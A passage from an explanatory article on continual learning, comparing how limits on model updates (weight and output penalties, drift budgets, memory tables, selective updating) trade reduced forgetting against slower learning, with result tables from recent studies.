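- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises differences between the network's outputs and those of a copy made before the new task. It retained more than plain training and still learned new tasks.
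- Replay, with 300 stored images per class, retained the most, although the representations kept changing.

The limit on outputs left more room for learning than the limit on weights, but this doesn't show that output penalties are better in general. Si and Qin chose a very strong weight penalty and treat it as an example of freezing rather than a fair competitor. They also kept a separate penalty for every earlier task, so the total penalty grows with each new task. If one penalty lets a weight move halfway to its new optimum, 19 equal penalties around the same anchor let it move only a twentieth of the way.

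A second experiment better isolates the loss of new learning. Si and Qin kept replay and added a penalty on changes to the first task's representation. As they strengthened the penalty, the representation changed less and forward accuracy fell, while accuracy on the first task stayed the same. Replay was already protecting that task, so the penalty reduced new learning without further reducing forgetting.

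### Learning less but keeping more

A looser limit can slow learning on every task and still leave the model better off. Li and colleagues combined replay of 2,000 stored images with either ordinary Adam or their drift-budget optimizer. Adding the average forgetting back to the final accuracy gives a rough estimate of how well the model did on each task just after learning it:

| Tasks | Optimizer | Just after learning (estimate) | At the end |
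|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adam | 84.7% | 73.6% |
| 10 | Drift budget | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| 100 | Adam | 88.4% | 62.9% |
| 100 | Drift budget | 83.5% | 75.8% |

On the longer stream, the budget reduced initial learning by about 5 points but raised the final score by 13. The 5-point estimate assumes that each task's best score came right after training on it.

Adding a second limit did not help in the long run. Without replay, LwF and the budget together reached the same final accuracy as the budget alone after 10 tasks, with less forgetting. After 100 tasks, they reached 66.2%, compared with 73.1% for the budget alone. The version with LwF forgot more, but by the same estimate the two versions learned each task about equally well, so slower learning doesn't explain the gap.

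### Writing new knowledge into a separate table

Another option is to leave the main weights unchanged and store new knowledge elsewhere. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 125 billion main parameters and a built-in memory table of another 51 billion. For each token, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up 16 rows of the table and adds what it finds to its internal signals at the second layer.

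Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples per language. One version changed only the table rows that the examples used, another kept training a single shared LoRA adapter, and a third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the main weights.

Wu measures drift just before the output layer, as

√( sum of squared changes / sum of squared original values )

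If a representation moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the drift is √(1/25), or 20%. A drift of 97% therefore means that the representations moved by almost their own length, not that the model lost 97% of its knowledge. To see what happened to the original model's abilities, Wu measured this on mathematics and code that had nothing to do with the training:

| Measure | Table only | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRAs |
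|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on maths text after one language | 25.2% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| Drift on maths text after seven | 26.4% | 97.3% | 64.4% |
| Words correct just after learning each language | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Words correct after all seven | 57% | 66% | 69% |
| Maths problems solved out of 128 (71 before training) | 68 | 32 | 94 |

Drift stayed low with the table partly because the model never uses the rows changed by training on a new language when it processes most general text. Successive changes also partly cancelled each other out. For the maths representations, the final squared drift was 15% of the sum of the squared changes over the seven rounds with the table, and 56% with the shared LoRA. It would have been 100% if the rounds had moved the representations in unrelated directions.

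The model learned new words less well with the table than with LoRA, especially in the hardest languages. Right after training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right with the table and 31 or 32 with LoRA. For Navajo, it got 6 right with the table and 23 with LoRA. In Armenian, which all three versions learned easily, it got 61 right with the table and 63 or 64 with LoRA.

The table did not protect earlier languages either. Their average loss rose by 0.31 after later training, compared with 0.30 for the shared LoRA and 0.16 for the merged ones. Different languages share some rows, including those for the fixed wording around every question, so training on a new language overwrites part of what the table stored for earlier ones. Drift on a language's own test words, measured from just after the model learned that language, tracked this forgetting closely (a rank correlation of 0.85),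 but drift on general text did not.

Wu concludes that an online learner should write new knowledge only into the table. The drift figures support this more clearly than the other results do. The merged LoRAs learned more, kept more and solved the most maths problems, despite a drift of 64%. Part of the change in maths scores came from formatting, since the number of answers the checker couldn't read rose from 56 to 96 with the shared LoRA and fell to 33 with the merged ones. The argument for the table depends on what would happen over hundreds of updates, but Wu tested only seven, in one order and with one random seed.

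The loss in learning may also be reducible. The table version trained 8 to 24 million parameters per language, while a LoRA adapter trained 2.8 billion, and both used the same step size. Wu suggests a larger step size or more rows for new content.

Updating only the last layer is a simpler way to keep most of a network fixed. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) did this with a monitor that predicts whether a robot's attempt at a task will fail. No monitor was best in all five simulated test suites. The updated monitor ranked failures better than a frozen one in four suites and worse in the fifth, and it did better in all five than a method that resets when it detects a change.

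### Updating only when errors persist

A model can also keep its usual step size and update less often. In Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, the model adds up its recent prediction errors and lets old ones fade:

new total = λ × old total + surprise

Surprise is a number calculated from the latest error. At each step, the model multiplies its running total of surprise by λ and adds the new surprise. It updates only when the total reaches a threshold, and then lowers the total. With λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 5, a single surprise of 3 fades without causing an update, while a surprise of 1 at every step causes one at the seventh step.

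The proof that noise rarely triggers an update requires surprise to average zero when nothing has changed. Raw squared errors don't meet this condition because they are never negative, so ordinary noise could keep pushing the total over the threshold.

Soriano and colleagues froze a forecasting model and attached a small LoRA adapter, which they updated either at every step or according to the threshold rule. On seven artificial data streams with built-in changes, the threshold version made 52% as many updates as the version that updated at every step, and kept 98.9% of its improvement in squared error over the frozen model. The threshold version made 1.87 times as many updates in the hardest fifth of the data as in the easiest fifth.

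Continuous updating had 0.3% lower squared error on average on these streams. In artificial data with frequent, learnable changes, almost every observation is useful, so skipping one usually reduces accuracy slightly.

The selective version did better than continuous updating on one real task, forecasting exchange rates 720 steps ahead. It updated at 9% of the steps, and continuous updating had a 1.8% higher squared error (p = 0.056). This is weak evidence, because Soriano and colleagues tested four forecasting distances and found no clear difference at the other three. Averaged over all four, the error was 0.761 for both the selective version and the frozen model, and 0.766 for continuous updating. Skipping updates avoided some harm here, but the remaining updates brought no visible gain.

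The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of which updates to skip mattered. Skipping half the updates at random would roughly halve the effective step size, and the tracking-error formula suggests that this would increase the error only slightly when the step size is near its best value. Random skipping at the same rate would be a useful control.

A learner can instead skip an update because a reading looks faulty. The heating controller in *From Data to Valves* (2026) learns continuously from its sensors. It checks for missing and out-of-range readings, guards against undefined losses and gradients, and clips gradients to a maximum length of 1. Such checks don't reduce learning as long as they reject only bad data, but they miss wrong readings within the normal range.

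### Networks that stop learning without any limit

A network can lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things, even if nothing restricts its updates, so update limits aren't always the cause of slow learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024), Dohare and colleagues showed that over long sequences of tasks, ordinary deep networks gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network.

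One way this can happen is that parts of the network switch off. Many networks contain units of the form

output = max(0, weight × input + shift)

Suppose earlier training has left a ReLU unit with a weight of 2 and a shift of −5, and its inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its output is then always 0, and so is its gradient. A larger step size doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. One such unit hardly matters, but a network with many of them has fewer units that can still learn.

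Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of little-used units to random values. More recent remedies include controlling how often each neuron fires, as in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026).

To check whether a limit is slowing learning, a developer can train a copy of the model on the new data without the limit. If the copy learns no faster, but a newly initialised network does, the model has probably lost plasticity. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) uses a related comparison, training networks on each task separately, on all tasks together and on the tasks in sequence, with the same stopping rule for each.

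A model can retain good plasticity when its updates are limited. Elsayed and colleagues tested a simulated robot on changing floors, and it kept adapting with capped updates, although the cap may not be the reason.

Limits that only accumulate are more worrying. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that a method can preserve old abilities simply by restricting further learning, and argues that a learner also needs a way to relax obsolete constraints. EWC has no way to do this, so its penalties keep restricting the network even when nobody needs the oldest skills any more.

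### When do the weights need to change at all?

If a model could learn everything it needs through notes or an improved prompt, its developer could freeze the weights and avoid the problem. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested how far this works, mainly on Qwen3-8B, and found that it depends on what has changed.

For changed facts, the study used four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. It trained the model on 500 changed facts at a time and also tested it on unchanged facts. The model learned the most new facts with GEPA, which rewrites the prompt. Its score on them reached 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Among the methods that change weights, reinforcement learning (GRPO) had the largest gain, 6.2 points.

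Self-distillation, which pulls the model towards its own previous outputs, slowed learning of the changed facts without protecting what the model already knew. The model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

Self-distillation also did well when the aim was to add skills. The model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance and lost nearly all of them after the biology round.

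Self-distillation also did well on a noisy task, predicting whether a company's shares would rise or fall after its annual report. The model trained year by year from 2015 to 2020, and its accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. The test years also ended in 2020, so the last figures come from very few years of data.

Other results suggest that notes alone are not enough for new skills. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gave models a short stream of puzzle-like tasks. Training the weights taught a model to solve new tasks, but learning through context did not. The training method, however, needed a stronger model as a teacher.

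*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) combined a stored memory of strategies with weight updates. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the combination scored 12 to 14 points higher on average than the same memory with frozen weights. The combination was slightly behind after the first of four rounds and ahead from the second onward. Its ScienceWorld score stayed at 52.4 after further training on two other sets of tasks.

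Bosch has used both approaches. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes an assistant that answers maintenance questions on a production line by looking up past problems in a graph outside the language model. By April 2026, it had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. This figure leaves out any wrong answers that users didn't flag. The operators track which stations' records are missing from the graph, because the assistant can't look up a repair that nobody has added.

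Bosch's predictive maintenance models have to recognise wear in sensor readings. A graph of past repairs is little help with that, so the models need new weights. Feuerriegel's five-year study found large savings from continual learning there. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested another method on Bosch data. It reconstructs old training examples from the network's own weights and mixes them with the new data, so the company doesn't have to store the originals. They report large performance gains, including on live machine data.

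### Measured savings and costs

The experiments used different models and measures, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable between rows.

| Limit | What it saved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong EWC (Si and Qin) | Representations stayed almost fixed | Poor learning of later tasks |
| Fixed representation, added to replay (Si and Qin) | Less internal change, but no gain on the first task | Lower accuracy on new tasks |
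| Drift budget with replay, 100 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 13 points of final accuracy | About 5 points just after learning |
| Updating only a memory table (Wu) | Drift on maths text of 26%, against 64% or 97% with LoRA | 12 to 13 points just after learning |
| Selective updates, artificial data (Soriano and colleagues) | 48% of updates | 1.1% of the improvement |
| Selective updates, exchange rates 720 steps ahead (Soriano and colleagues) | 91% of updates, and a 1.8% rise in error | No measured loss |
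| Self-distillation, new skills (*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*) | All three skills at or above their starting level | Not measured separately |
| Self-distillation, changed facts (*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*) | Nothing measurable | Few new facts learned, and half the score on unchanged facts |
| Frozen weights with a strategy memory (*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning*) | All weight updates | 12 to 14 points on average |
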